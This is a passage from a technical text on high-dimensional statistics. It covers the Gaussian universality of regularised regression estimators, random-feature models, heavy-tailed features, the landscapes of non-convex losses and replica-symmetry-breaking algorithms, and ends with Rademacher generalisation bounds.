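If the entries are independent, these derivatives do not depend on xᵢⱼ. Swapping xᵢⱼ for a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance therefore leaves the expected values of the first three terms unchanged, so only the last can change. The cube of an entry is of order n^(−3/2), and M‴ is of order 1/n because xᵢⱼ appears in only one of the n losses. Each swap therefore changes the expected minimum by about n^(−5/2). Since the number of entries, np, is of order n², swapping them all changes it by about 1/√n, which vanishes in the limit.

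The minimum need not be a smooth function of the entries, so proofs work with a smooth approximation to it. M‴ also contains the cube of the coefficient βⱼ, so a single very large coefficient can make the effect of a swap non-negligible.

Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, turn this argument into a general theorem for features with independent entries. The theorem requires that, with high probability, no coefficient error exceeds a small power of p, for both the non-Gaussian and the Gaussian features. To draw conclusions about the estimator from the minimum, they compare restricted and unrestricted minima, as the CGMT proofs do. The swapping argument shows that both minima are nearly the same for the two kinds of features, so the estimator's error has the same limit.

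Han and Shen verify the bound on the coefficients for ridge regression, the lasso and penalised robust regression. For robust regression, they assume slightly more than six finite moments for the features and none for the errors. Their result covers the Huber and absolute losses, which El Karoui's leave-one-out proof for non-Gaussian features excluded. For the lasso, the whole distribution of the estimates carries over from the Gaussian case, including the approximate normality of the debiased coefficients. The Gaussian noise in those coefficients therefore comes from the sum of many small errors, not from Gaussian features.

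Independence matters here, since uncorrelated features are not enough. Suppose all the features are zero in a random half of the observations and independent Gaussians with variance 2 in the other half. Every feature has variance one and no two are correlated. But only n/2 observations carry information, so the excess risk of least squares tends to σ²γ/(1 − 2γ) instead of σ²γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.4 this is 2σ², three times the Gaussian value. Han and Shen construct a counterexample of this general kind for least squares, and their simulations show that the ridge and lasso errors change too.

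### Features with Gaussian projections

Features that are not independent need a different condition. In *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, first presented in 2022, Saeed and Montanari (2026) call a set of coefficient vectors a domain of Gaussianity if the projection xᵀβ of the features is approximately Gaussian for every β in the set, with an error that vanishes uniformly. When the entries of x are independent with variance one, the central limit theorem implies that the vectors of bounded length whose largest coefficient tends to zero form such a set.

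In their main theorem, Saeed and Montanari prove that if the minimisation runs over a domain of Gaussianity, the minimised objective has the same limit as with Gaussian features. The theorem requires light-tailed projections but not a convex loss. An earlier proof for dependent features needed strong convexity because it tracked how the minimiser moves with each swap. Saeed and Montanari avoid this by rotating the whole matrix gradually from a Gaussian G to the non-Gaussian X, using sin(t)X + cos(t)G with t running from 0 to π/2, and bounding the change in a smoothed minimum.

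The theorem does not follow directly from the approximate normality of xᵢᵀβ for each fixed β, because β̂ depends on the same xᵢ. The fitted values xᵢᵀβ̂ on the training data are usually not Gaussian, even when the features are, because fitting pulls each one towards its response through the proximal operator.

Two of their examples show that the minimum training error can differ from its Gaussian value outside the domain. In the first, each observation has a single nonzero feature, equal to ±√p and in a random position. The coefficients must all be ±1/√p, and the loss is |xᵀβ|. Every allowed β then has a loss of exactly 1 on every observation, whereas Gaussian features with the same covariance give a minimum average loss of at most √(2/π), or about 0.80. In the second, the features are independent and equal to ±1, β has length one, and the loss is zero when xᵀβ = ±1. Setting one coefficient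 to 1 and the rest to 0 gives zero training error, whereas with Gaussian features the minimum stays above a positive constant when n/p is large.

Equal training errors do not imply equal test errors, so Saeed and Montanari add s times the test error to the training objective, for a small number s. The derivative of the minimum with respect to s, at s = 0, is the test error of the minimiser. Since the minimum has a universal limit for every small s, the test error does too, provided the Gaussian limit is differentiable at s = 0. A convex loss with a strongly convex penalty is also sufficient if the training and test errors converge in the Gaussian model. If many parameter vectors fit the data exactly, a similar result holds for the lowest test error among vectors that nearly fit the data.

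### Random features

The main application is a two-layer neural network with a fixed first layer. Let the input z be a standard Gaussian vector in d dimensions. The first layer has p random weight vectors wⱼ of length about one, and feature j is

xⱼ = g(wⱼᵀz),

where g is a nonlinear function such as tanh. Training adjusts only the second layer, which is a linear model in the p features. These features are all functions of the same d inputs, so when p is larger than d they lie on a curved d-dimensional surface in p dimensions and look nothing like a Gaussian cloud.

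The equivalent Gaussian model replaces each feature by

xⱼ = c₀ + c₁wⱼᵀz + c₂uⱼ,

where the uⱼ are independent standard normal variables. With Z standard normal, the constants are c₀ = E[g(Z)], c₁ = E[Zg(Z)] and c₂² = E[g(Z)²] − c₀² − c₁². The first two terms are the best linear approximation to g. What is left over is uncorrelated with the input, and because random weight vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, the leftovers of two different features are almost uncorrelated with each other. They therefore act like independent noise, even though they are exact functions of z. For tanh, c₀ = 0, c₁ is about 0.606 and c₂ about 0.166, so 93% of a feature's variance is linear in the input.

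*The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) established the exact limits for ridge regression. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (Hu and Lu, 2020) proved the equivalence for other smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss, as n, p and d grow in proportion. The theorem assumes Gaussian weights, a strongly convex smooth penalty and an odd function g with bounded derivatives. The proof swaps whole rows of the feature matrix, because the entries within a row are dependent, and uses a central limit theorem for the projections of each row. In simulations with d = 200 and n = 600, the random-feature and Gaussian models had nearly the same training and test errors. The same held for g(t) = max(t, 0), which the theorem does not cover because it is not odd.

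Saeed and Montanari drop the convexity assumption and also treat neural tangent features, which come from linearising a two-layer network around its random starting weights. Their theorem restricts the coefficients to a domain of Gaussianity, but for some overparameterised problems they prove that the unrestricted problem has a minimiser in this domain.

### What happens as the number of features grows

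Under the equivalent model, we can calculate the error from the ridge formula for correlated features. In our example, there are n = 600 observations and d = 200 inputs, g = tanh, and the response is a linear function of the inputs with signal strength s² = 1 and noise variance σ² = 0.25. The part of the signal that the p features cannot represent acts as extra noise during fitting and also adds to the excess risk.

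| Number of features p | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best ridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.721 | 0.681 |
| 250 | 0.445 | 0.328 |
| 600 | infinite | 0.172 |
| 1200 | 0.400 | 0.136 |
| 3000 | 0.186 | 0.118 |
| no limit | 0.114 | 0.106 |

Without a penalty, the error has the double-descent peak at p = n, but here the second descent goes far below the first, and the best model has as many features as possible. In the uncorrelated model of the ridge section, adding parameters meant estimating a larger vector. Here the true relationship always involves the same 200 inputs, and additional random features represent it better.

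The last row has a simple explanation. When p is very large, the inner products between the feature vectors of different observations, divided by p, approach those of the inputs multiplied by c₁²/d, plus c₂² for each observation with itself. The minimum-norm fit is then the same as ridge regression on the original 200 inputs, with a penalty of

λ = (d/n)c₂²/c₁².

This is about 0.025 for tanh, while the best penalty, σ²d/(ns²), is about 0.083. Adding an explicit penalty to make up the difference lowers the error to 0.106, exactly that of the best ridge regression on the inputs themselves, so the nonlinearity contributes only regularisation here.

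This limitation also applies to nonlinear responses. In Hu and Lu's limit, the prediction for a new case is a multiple of the true score plus independent Gaussian noise. A random-feature model at these proportions can therefore learn only the linear part of the relationship between input and response, and the rest acts as noise. To learn more, a network would need a trained first layer or many more observations relative to the input dimension.

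### Three kinds of universality

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, separate three properties that the literature often calls by the same name:

- performance universality: the test error is the same as with Gaussian features of equal mean and covariance;
- score universality: the score xᵀβ̂ of a new case is approximately Gaussian;
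- minimiser universality: the estimator β̂ itself behaves like a Gaussian vector.

None of these needs Gaussian features, and the first can hold without the second. In their main experiment, the response is linear in p = 30 independent features, each with a two-peaked distribution, and there are n = 50 observations. The estimator has a ridge penalty and the loss

(1 − η)r² + η|r|,

where r is the residual and η runs from 0 to 1. At η = 0, the scores are visibly non-Gaussian, but Gaussian features still give the right test error. As soon as the loss includes some of the absolute value, they no longer do.

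The leave-one-out derivation explains the difference. It uses the distribution of the features in two places. We took the second term of the prediction error uᵢ = εᵢ − xᵢᵀ(β̂₋ᵢ − β₀) to be Gaussian, and we took b = xᵢᵀH₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ to be the same for every observation.

Suppose one feature equals ±1 and has a large true coefficient. A ridge penalty shrinks that coefficient, so the prediction error contains a term ±c, where c is the amount of shrinkage. This term does not average out. Squared loss depends only on the variance of the prediction error, and the term adds c² to that variance whatever the shape of its distribution. The absolute and Huber losses also depend on the shape. Theorems that require every coefficient to be small exclude this case.

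To describe the general case, let β̄ be the mean of β̂ over training sets. Yaakoubi and colleagues find that the score of a new case behaves like

xᵀβ̄ + eZ,

where Z is an independent standard normal variable. The random error in β̂ still adds up to Gaussian noise of variance e², but xᵀβ̄ keeps whatever distribution the features give it. The score is Gaussian only if xᵀβ̄ is. Instead of a few numbers, the unknowns now include the whole vector β̄, which solves

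∇f(β̄) + E[x(U − prox(U; b))]/b = 0, with U = xᵀβ̄ + eZ.

Here f is the penalty, the proximal operator is for the loss at the response y, and the expectation is over the actual joint distribution of x and y. For squared loss and a linear response, the equations depend on the features only through their mean and covariance.

To derive these equations, Yaakoubi and colleagues assume without proof that a version of the CGMT holds for non-Gaussian features with good concentration properties. They also assume minimiser universality in their formula for the scores. The penalty must be smooth and strongly convex, which rules out the lasso.

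Score universality fails most naturally in classification. If the features form one Gaussian cloud per class, a useful classifier points in a direction that separates the clouds, and along that direction the pooled features have two peaks, so they are not Gaussian. This is why the formulas for two Gaussian classes had to represent each class separately. On MNIST digits, Yaakoubi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate 3s and 6s from 4s and 7s. Its scores were clearly non-Gaussian, and replacing the images with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance gave a noticeably different test error. Their formula matched both the scores and the error.

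### A surrogate that keeps the joint distribution

Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, prove a result of this type without the conjecture, and their theorem includes the lasso. They replace the training problem, which involves n random observations, by one with a single Gaussian vector. In the scaling of the lasso section, but with the factor 1/√n written outside the features, the estimator minimises f(w) + Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢᵀw/√n). The surrogate minimises

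f(w) + (ν/2)wᵀΣw − (a + τg)ᵀw,

where Σ = E[xxᵀ] and g is a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance Σ. The penalty f stays exactly as it was. The numbers ν and τ and the fixed vector a summarise the effect of the loss and the data.

To find them, let β̄ be the mean of the surrogate's solution divided by √n, and let e² be the variance of its score, averaged over new cases. Write U = xᵀβ̄ + eZ as before, r = prox(U; b), and ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the derivatives of the loss with respect to the score. Then

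- τ² = E[ℓ′(r)²]
- ν = E[ℓ″(r)/(1 + bℓ″(r))]
- a = √n(νΣβ̄ − E[xℓ′(r)]).

The remaining unknown b measures how strongly the surrogate's scores respond to changes in its linear term. The expectations use the actual joint distribution of features and labels, as in the equations of Yaakoubi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues prove that the system has exactly one solution under conditions that logistic regression meets.

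For a lasso penalty λ and uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance one, the surrogate's solution is

wⱼ = η(aⱼ + τZⱼ; λ)/ν,

where η is soft thresholding and the Zⱼ are independent standard normal variables. This is the same operation as in the Gaussian theory of the lasso. The non-Gaussian features enter only through a, τ and ν.

The proof connects the two problems by a path. At time t, each observation stays in the data with probability t. The surrogate's quadratic term and its fixed linear term have weight 1 − t, and its random term has weight √(1 − t). At t = 0 only the surrogate is left, and at t = 1 only the original problem. Zhang and colleagues show that, with the constants above, the mean of the solution and the variance of its scores stay the same along the whole path, up to errors that vanish as n grows. The estimator and its surrogate therefore have the same limiting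 prediction risk. For labels ±1, the classification error is

E[Φ(−y·xᵀβ̄/e)].

They also prove that the score of a new case with given features is approximately Gaussian over repeated training sets. The earlier paper assumed this. The lasso coefficients need not be Gaussian, since many are exactly zero.

The theorem has two main conditions. The loss must have bounded derivatives, so the theorem covers logistic loss but not squared loss. The data must satisfy a Poincaré inequality, meaning that the variance of any smooth function of an observation is at most a constant times its mean squared gradient. Smooth transformations of Gaussian vectors satisfy this if they do not stretch distances too much, even when the resulting features are strongly dependent. Heavy-tailed features violate it. So do features that take only a few values, because a smooth function can be flat around each value and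 still differ from one value to the next. The lasso result also requires that no projection of the features is too concentrated near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on a partly synthetic data set about diamonds, using ℓ₁-penalised logistic regression to predict whether the price exceeds $3,000. With n = 512 and p = 256, the predicted classification errors closely matched the simulated ones over a range of penalties. A theory that models each class as a single Gaussian gave a different error curve, and a visible discrepancy remained with a mixture of ten Gaussians per class. The surrogate also predicted which coefficients the lasso would select, but the theorem does not cover selection.

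### One random scale per observation

The zero-or-doubled example above violates the second part of the leave-one-out argument, that b is the same for every observation. Its features have the form xᵢ = vᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is a standard Gaussian vector and vᵢ is a random scale shared by all the features of observation i. Such data arise when some observations are more extreme than others in all their features, as when all stock returns are large on a turbulent day. Assuming a Poincaré inequality excludes such data, because the length of xᵢ does not settle near a fixed value. Universality fails for these features even with squared loss.

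For least squares with γ < 1, the trace argument still gives the error. Let b now be the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹. Observation i has xᵢᵀH₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ ≈ vᵢ²b, so the equation becomes

E[v²b/(1 + v²b)] = γ,

and the squared estimation error ‖β̂ − β₀‖² tends to σ²b. If every vᵢ is 1, this is the usual b = γ/(1 − γ). For any other scale with E[v²] = 1, b is larger, because the function t/(1 + t) bends downwards. This agrees with Mourtada's finding that Gaussian features are close to the easiest possible for least squares.

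Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*, derive equations for this model with a general convex loss and a ridge penalty. They use the replica method, so the results are not proofs. Their scales can have such heavy tails that the features have infinite variance. One might expect this to make estimation harder, but when there are many observations per parameter it has the opposite effect. Suppose that the probability of v² exceeding t falls like t^(−a). For ridge regression and the Huber loss, with errors of finite variance, the squared estimation error per coefficient then falls as

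- (n/p)^(−1) if a > 1
- 1/[(n/p) log(n/p)] if a = 1
- (n/p)^(−1/a) if a < 1.

The rates for least squares follow from the trace equation. When b is small and E[v²] is finite, the left side is about bE[v²], so b is proportional to γ. When a < 1, the left side is of order bᵃ instead, so b is of order γ^(1/a). This is because the left side comes mainly from observations with v² above 1/b. These observations determine the coefficients precisely because their features are large while the noise in the response is not.

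For squared loss with a > 1, the leading term depends only on the noise variance and the mean of v². The shape of the scale distribution therefore stops mattering as n/p grows, though it does matter at a fixed ratio. Adomaityte and colleagues also find that when the errors in the response have heavy tails, the Huber loss can fall short of the best achievable error even with the best k, and then also needs a ridge penalty.

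### Independent heavy-tailed features

Extreme values can also occur in isolated entries, as when interference disturbs a single sensor. *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise i.i.d. Heavy-tailed Data* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) studies independent features whose probability of exceeding t in absolute value falls like t^(−α), with a tail index α between 0 and 2. The variance is infinite, so Han and Shen's theorem does not apply. The paper's results also come from the replica method and have not yet been proved, but simulations with the Huber loss closely match them.

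With Gaussian features, each observation has a tiny influence on any given coefficient, and these influences average out to the same effective noise and curvature for all coefficients. With heavy-tailed features, a few observations have enormous entries for a given feature and largely determine its coefficient. These observations differ from feature to feature, so the same fit can estimate some coefficients very accurately and others poorly. Because no finite set of numbers describes this behaviour, Takanami and colleagues replace the usual fixed-point equations with an equation for the distribution of a random function, which describes how the training loss responds to a change in one coefficient.

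A different kind of universality still holds for symmetric features. Their distribution affects the limiting error only through the tail index α and a constant that sets how frequent extreme values are, so its shape near the centre has no effect.

When n/p is large, the typical prediction error is of order

(n/p)^(−1/α),

compared with (n/p)^(−1/2) for Gaussian features. With α = 1, the index of the Cauchy distribution, four times as many observations per parameter cut the typical error to a quarter instead of a half. Features with a shared scale have the same rate: their tail index is α = 2a, and the square root of (n/p)^(−1/a) is (n/p)^(−1/α). At finite n/p, however, the best possible predictions are more accurate with independent heavy-tailed entries than with a shared scale.

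The probability of a large prediction error falls exponentially in n/p when the features are Gaussian, but much more slowly when they are heavy-tailed. The prediction error for a new case, leaving out the noise in its response, is a sum of coefficient errors multiplied by heavy-tailed features, so it is heavy-tailed too. Its scale is of order (n/p)^(−1/α), and the probability that it exceeds a fixed size is proportional to the scale raised to the power α, which is p/n, so four times as much data makes large errors only four times rarer. The mean squared prediction error stays infinite at every ratio n/p because the new case can itself have an extreme feature.

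## Losses that are not convex

Almost every exact formula so far relies on a convex loss and penalty. A strictly convex objective has at most one local minimum, so any algorithm that converges to a minimum finds the same estimator. Removing one observation moves that estimator only slightly, which is why the leave-one-out argument works. Convexity also provides the upper bound in the convex Gaussian min-max theorem.

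Without convexity, removing an observation can turn a distant local minimum into the global one. Gordon's inequality still gives a lower bound on the minimum training loss, but the bound is generally not tight. State evolution still tracks AMP exactly, but AMP reaches only some of the local minima. The universality theorem of Saeed and Montanari covers non-convex losses, but it only shows that the limit is the same as for Gaussian features, and one still has to find that limit.

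### Models with a few projections

Suppose that the features are Gaussian and that the response depends on them only through a few weighted sums, plus noise. The fitted model also uses a few weighted sums, and their number stays fixed while n and p grow. This class includes:

- phase retrieval, where a sensor records the intensity (xᵀβ₀)² and loses the sign of xᵀβ₀;
- a small two-layer neural network, which predicts from Σⱼ aⱼg(wⱼᵀx), and whose first-layer weights wⱼ are trained, unlike those of a random-feature model;
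- regression with the Tukey loss, which equals (k²/6)[1 − (1 − r²/k²)³] when |r| ≤ k and stays at k²/6 beyond that.

Under the Tukey loss, an observation whose residual exceeds k in absolute value has no influence on the fit, while under the Huber loss it has a constant influence, however large the residual.

### The Kac–Rice formula

One way to study a non-convex objective is to count its local minima. With a single parameter, minima are zeros of the derivative f(β) at which f increases. Near a zero with slope f′, the absolute value of f stays below a small number δ on an interval of length about 2δ/|f′|. Integrating |f′|/(2δ) over all points where |f| < δ therefore counts each zero exactly once. Taking the average over data sets and letting δ go to zero gives the Kac–Rice formula:

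expected number of zeros = ∫ (density of f(β) at 0) × E[|f′(β)| given f(β) = 0] dβ.

With p parameters, the gradient replaces f, and the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) replaces f′. To count minima, we include only points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues.

Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*, apply this formula to the class of models above. The expected number can grow or shrink exponentially in n, so they derive an upper bound on its exponent. For unpenalised regression, consider the minima at distance e from β₀ whose residuals r have a particular joint distribution with the noise. The exponent per observation is at most

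γ[½ + L − ½ log(γE[ψ(r)²]/e²)] − D.

Here L is the average logarithm of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which comes from the Hessian's determinant. The other terms in the bracket come from the density of the gradient at zero and the volume of the region at distance e. D is a relative entropy. If we chose β without looking at the data, the residuals would be distributed like ε + eZ, and the probability that the empirical distribution of n residuals is close to some other distribution falls like exp(−nD).

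Least squares provides a check, because it has exactly one minimum and the exponent there must be zero. At γ = 0.5, its excess risk is σ² and each residual is half the corresponding prediction error. D and γ times the bracket are then both 0.443, so they cancel.

The probability that at least one minimum exists is at most the expected number of minima. If the exponent is negative, minima of that kind therefore exist only with exponentially small probability. If the exponent is zero for one combination of distributions and negative for all others, every local minimum has the same limiting training error, test error and distribution of fitted values. Asgari and colleagues call this "rate trivialisation".

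They prove that it occurs for strictly convex losses, and they apply the result to multinomial regression, where there are several coefficient vectors and Gordon's comparison has no general two-sided version. A positive exponent is much harder to interpret, because a few rare data sets with enormous numbers of minima can dominate the average, and a typical data set may have none.

### When all minima have the same limit

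For non-convex losses and a single projection, Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, give sufficient conditions for rate trivialisation. In the regression case, the loss must be smooth with bounded curvature, and its average curvature

E[ρ″(ε + tZ)]

must be positive for every t up to a chosen radius. This means that the expected loss rises steadily as β moves away from β₀, even though the loss for a single observation may level off. The theorem then applies once n/p exceeds a constant, which is larger when the average curvature is small compared with the maximum curvature. Earlier general results needed n to be at least of order p log p.

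The limiting error solves the same two equations as in robust regression. One of them is E[prox′(u; b)] = 1 − γ, where u = ε + eZ.

Non-convexity adds two conditions. First, b must be small enough for ρ(x) + (x − z)²/(2b) to be convex in x, so that the proximal operator has a single value and does not jump. For the Tukey loss, whose curvature is never below −0.8, this means b < 1.25. The second condition is

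E[(1 − prox′(u; b))²] < γ.

For a smooth convex loss, 1 − prox′ lies between 0 and 1, so squaring it makes it smaller, and the condition follows from E[prox′(u; b)] = 1 − γ. But where a loss curves downwards, prox′ exceeds 1 and can become very large. Physicists call this condition the replicon condition. It keeps the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues above zero, so the solution can describe a true minimum.

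If the system has only one solution, all minima in the region the theorem covers have the limits it gives. Montanari and Saeed expect there to be only one minimum, but they do not prove this.

### A worked example with the Tukey loss

Montanari and Saeed test the theory with k = 1 and s² = 1. The noise takes the values ±A with total probability 98% and ±10A with total probability 2%. They set the noise variance to about 0.37, which puts the ordinary errors at ±0.35 and the outliers at ±3.5, far into the flat part of the loss. (This noise does not favour the Tukey loss with k = 1. The classical formula gives V ≈ 0.65 for it and 0.37 for least squares, so the example tests the theory of the minima and not the merits of the loss.)

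Iterating the two equations gives a stable solution when the number of observations per parameter, n/p, is above about five (γ < 0.2). As n/p falls towards five, the left side of the replicon condition rises to γ, and below that iteration gives no stable solution.

Montanari and Saeed ran gradient descent from 30 random starting points on each of 30 data sets with p = 200. Runs on the same data set ended at the same point above this threshold ratio but at very different points below it. In separate simulations with n = 10,000, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian approached zero near the same ratio. Above the threshold, the errors of gradient descent with p = 500 agreed closely with the equations.

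The theorem guarantees the common limit only when n/p is sufficiently large. The change at 5 is a conjecture based on where the replicon condition fails and on these simulations. The theorem also covers only minima within a chosen distance of β₀. Farther away, most residuals lie in the flat part of the loss, and the bound allows exponentially many minima, although their training loss should be clearly higher.

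### A proof of the replica formula

Physicists have long used the replica method to predict the error of the global minimiser of non-convex objectives. A proof that covers a broad class of them appears in Vilucchio, Dandi and colleagues (2025), *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions*. It squeezes the minimum training objective between two bounds:

1. Gordon's inequality gives a lower bound, which is again the value of a min-max problem in a few scalar unknowns.
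2. AMP gives an upper bound, since the minimum cannot exceed the objective at any point that an algorithm reaches. The algorithm starts from a vector built from β₀ and the solution of the scalar problem. If the replicon condition holds, its steps shrink geometrically, and the objective converges to the lower bound.

This version of AMP starts from a point that depends on the unknown β₀, so it can be used in the proof but not in practice. Vilucchio and colleagues add a small multiple of the estimation error to the objective and differentiate, as in the universality proofs, to get from the minimum value to the error.

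Their theorem assumes independent Gaussian features and proximal operators that do not jump at the solution. It also requires either that the loss grow without limit and the penalty at least quadratically, or that the length of β be bounded. With a penalty, the replicon condition involves the slopes of both proximal operators. When this condition fails, the formula is wrong and a more complicated one is needed. The theorem covers only global minimisers, whereas Montanari and Saeed also control the other local minima, but only at larger n/p.

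Vilucchio and colleagues compare losses for regression with contaminated Gaussian noise and a ridge penalty. They add a small term to the Tukey loss so that it keeps growing. After tuning, this loss has a lower error than the Huber and squared losses, and simulations agree with the predictions, though the proof does not yet cover the tuning. A non-convex loss can have a lower error because, with contaminated noise, the best proximal operator from the section on robust regression can have a slope above 1, which is impossible for the proximal operator of a convex loss.

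Another application extends the theory of negative ridge penalties to losses such as the Huber loss. With a negative penalty, the objective goes to minus infinity as β grows, but a local minimum remains if the penalty is not too negative. Vilucchio and colleagues compute the lowest training objective for each length of β and find a barrier between this minimum and the region where the objective falls without limit. In simulations with p = 1000, gradient descent converged to the local minimum when it started inside the barrier and diverged when it started outside.

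### Phase retrieval and gradient descent

Gradient descent can succeed even when the expected number of spurious minima is exponentially large. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, study this in a noiseless version of phase retrieval. They restrict β to unit length and use the loss

(v² − v₀²)²/(0.01 + v₀²),

where v = xᵀβ and v₀ = xᵀβ₀. They reduce the Kac–Rice exponents to problems with a few scalar unknowns, which they solve numerically. This reduction follows the standards of theoretical physics and is not a full proof.

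A random starting point is almost perpendicular to β₀, so the minima perpendicular to β₀ are the ones most likely to trap gradient descent. The bound on their expected number grows exponentially until n/p reaches about 7.5. But many of these points stop being minima much earlier. The exponent depends on the bulk of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and a single negative eigenvalue does not change it. Maillard and colleagues therefore use random-matrix theory to check for one separately. They find that such an eigenvalue appears, with an eigenvector that points partly towards β₀, at these ratios:

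- n/p ≈ 2.8 for the minima with the highest training loss;
- n/p ≈ 4.4 for those with the lowest training loss.

The most numerous minima become unstable at a ratio between these two. In simulations with p = 512, gradient descent began to succeed close to that ratio, in line with an earlier estimate of about 4. To reduce finite-size effects, Maillard and colleagues first held the inner product with β₀ fixed and then ran the algorithm without this constraint.

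When gradient descent failed, the training loss, Hessian eigenvalues and joint distribution of fitted and true scores at the points where it ended closely matched the predictions for the most numerous minima. At these points, v² is close to v₀² for many training observations even though β is perpendicular to β₀, so the model has fitted the data without learning the signal.

The agreement is weaker when gradient descent starts from a point correlated with β₀. It then succeeds at ratios where the theory still predicts stable minima. Maillard and colleagues suspect that the discrepancy comes from finite-size effects and from using an average count instead of a typical one.

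Phase retrieval also shows that an exponential count does not prove that minima exist. If the only requirement is that the bulk of the eigenvalues be nonnegative, the count of points perpendicular to β₀ stays exponential at every finite ratio, even though other researchers have proved that the spurious minima disappear at a finite ratio. Maillard and colleagues obtain their threshold of 7.5 by also requiring that the loss not curve downwards in the direction of β₀.

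### Replica symmetry breaking

When n/p is too small to satisfy the replicon condition, the objective can have many well-separated points that are almost as good as the global minimum. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking, where the replicas are copies of the estimator fitted to the same data. When the condition holds, the inner product of two near-optimal replicas is almost the same for every pair, so a single number describes it. When the symmetry breaks, the inner product varies from pair to pair, and the formula for the minimum contains a non-decreasing function instead of that number.

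Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive such a formula with the replica method. It remains a conjecture in general, but under suitable conditions it reduces to the simpler, already proved formula when n/p is large. Their theorems instead concern which training and test errors an algorithm can reach in polynomial time.

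Suppose the model uses one weighted sum and both β and β₀ have length one. The algorithm of Montanari and Zhou first runs AMP, which converges to a vector of squared length q ≤ 1 whose inner product with β₀ is r. It then adds many small steps, each nearly perpendicular to all previous ones, until the vector has length one. These steps reduce the training loss but do not change the inner product with β₀.

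During the second stage, the fitted value of a training observation moves like

(1 + hₜ)dBₜ, with t running from q to 1,

where B is a Brownian motion. The algorithm can choose hₜ from the response and the path so far, as long as E[hₜ²] ≤ γ. It takes larger steps where extra randomness lowers the expected final loss and smaller steps where it raises it. On a new observation there is no such adjustment, so the second stage lowers the training error without improving r, the only quantity on which the test error depends. As γ goes to zero, the constraint removes this freedom to overfit.

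The best choice of hₜ solves a stochastic control problem. Montanari and Zhou prove that the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the resulting training error and that no other algorithm of this two-stage form does better. The same approach covers models with several weighted sums, including small two-layer networks.

### An experiment with a mismatched activation

In one experiment, the response is

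y = A·max(0, xᵀβ₀) + ε,

with noise of variance one. The function max(0, t) is the ReLU, a standard activation function in neural networks. The fitted model uses a different activation, g(t) = t + √2(t² − 1), and training maximises the average of yᵢg(xᵢᵀβ) over vectors of length one. Montanari and Zhou consider a weak signal and many observations per parameter, a limit in which only the product S = A²n/p matters.

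They compare the predictions for the two-stage algorithm with simulations of projected gradient descent, which rescales β to length one after each step. The simulations used p = 100 and 200 observations per parameter. They also tried activations with a cubic term instead of a quadratic one. Solving their equations gives the cosines below between the estimate and β₀. The cubic activation here is t + (2/√6)(t³ − 3t), whose nonlinear part has the same weight as that of the quadratic activation.

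| S | Bayes AMP | Two-stage, quadratic activation | Two-stage, cubic activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Projected gradient descent closely matched the two-stage predictions for both kinds of activation. Both methods had much larger test errors than Bayes AMP, which uses the true activation and the noise distribution.

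For the quadratic activation, the gap comes from the objective itself, not from poor optimisation. The best q in this case is 1, so the second stage does nothing, and the replica formula gives the same value for the global optimum. At S = 4, the average of yᵢg(xᵢᵀβ̂), divided by A, is 1.70 on the training data and 0.54 on new data.

With the cubic activation, the corresponding values are 1.85 and 0.16. The best q is about 0.41, and the second stage contributes roughly two thirds of the training value. So the algorithm fits the training data better than it does with the quadratic activation, but predicts worse.

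### Is the two-stage algorithm optimal?

Montanari and Zhou expect that no polynomial-time algorithm can reach a lower training error, but they have not proved it. They base this on similar problems in the theory of disordered magnets, where researchers have proved matching limits for algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data.

Those proofs use the overlap gap property. In the simplest form of this property, the inner product between any two near-optimal solutions never falls within a certain interval. If one gradually replaces the data, the output of a smooth algorithm changes gradually, so at some point its inner product with the original output must enter that interval. The algorithm therefore cannot stay near-optimal throughout. Such a proof would not cover polynomial-time algorithms that are not smooth in this sense.

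Even when one objective is hard to minimise, another method may still learn β₀. Maleki and colleagues give the example of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random network. A natural objective for this problem has an overlap gap even where the problem is easy, and a modified objective avoids the obstacle. In the ReLU experiment, Bayes AMP runs in polynomial time and finds β₀ more accurately without minimising the training objective.

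## Generalisation bounds compared with exact errors

An exact limit gives the test error of one estimator under one model of the data. Most of statistical learning theory proves a different kind of statement, an upper bound that holds for every distribution in a broad class. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

test error ≤ training error + complexity term,

where the complexity term depends on n, δ and the set of parameter vectors that the algorithm can choose from. The usual proof is by uniform convergence. It bounds the gap between test and training error for all β in the set at once, so the bound also covers β̂, however the algorithm found it.

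### A Rademacher bound for linear models

A common way to measure complexity is to ask how well the set can fit random labels. Let ξ₁, …, ξₙ be independent random signs. For linear functions with ‖β‖ ≤ B, the Rademacher complexity is the average of

max over ‖β‖ ≤ B of (1/n) Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢᵀβ.

The best β points along Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ, so the maximum is B‖Σᵢ ξᵢxᵢ‖/n. For features of variance one, the squared length of this sum averages np, so the complexity is at most B√(p/n). If the slope of the loss never exceeds 1 in size, as with the logistic loss, the largest gap between test and training error over the set is on average at most twice the complexity:

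2B√(p/n), which tends to 2B√γ.

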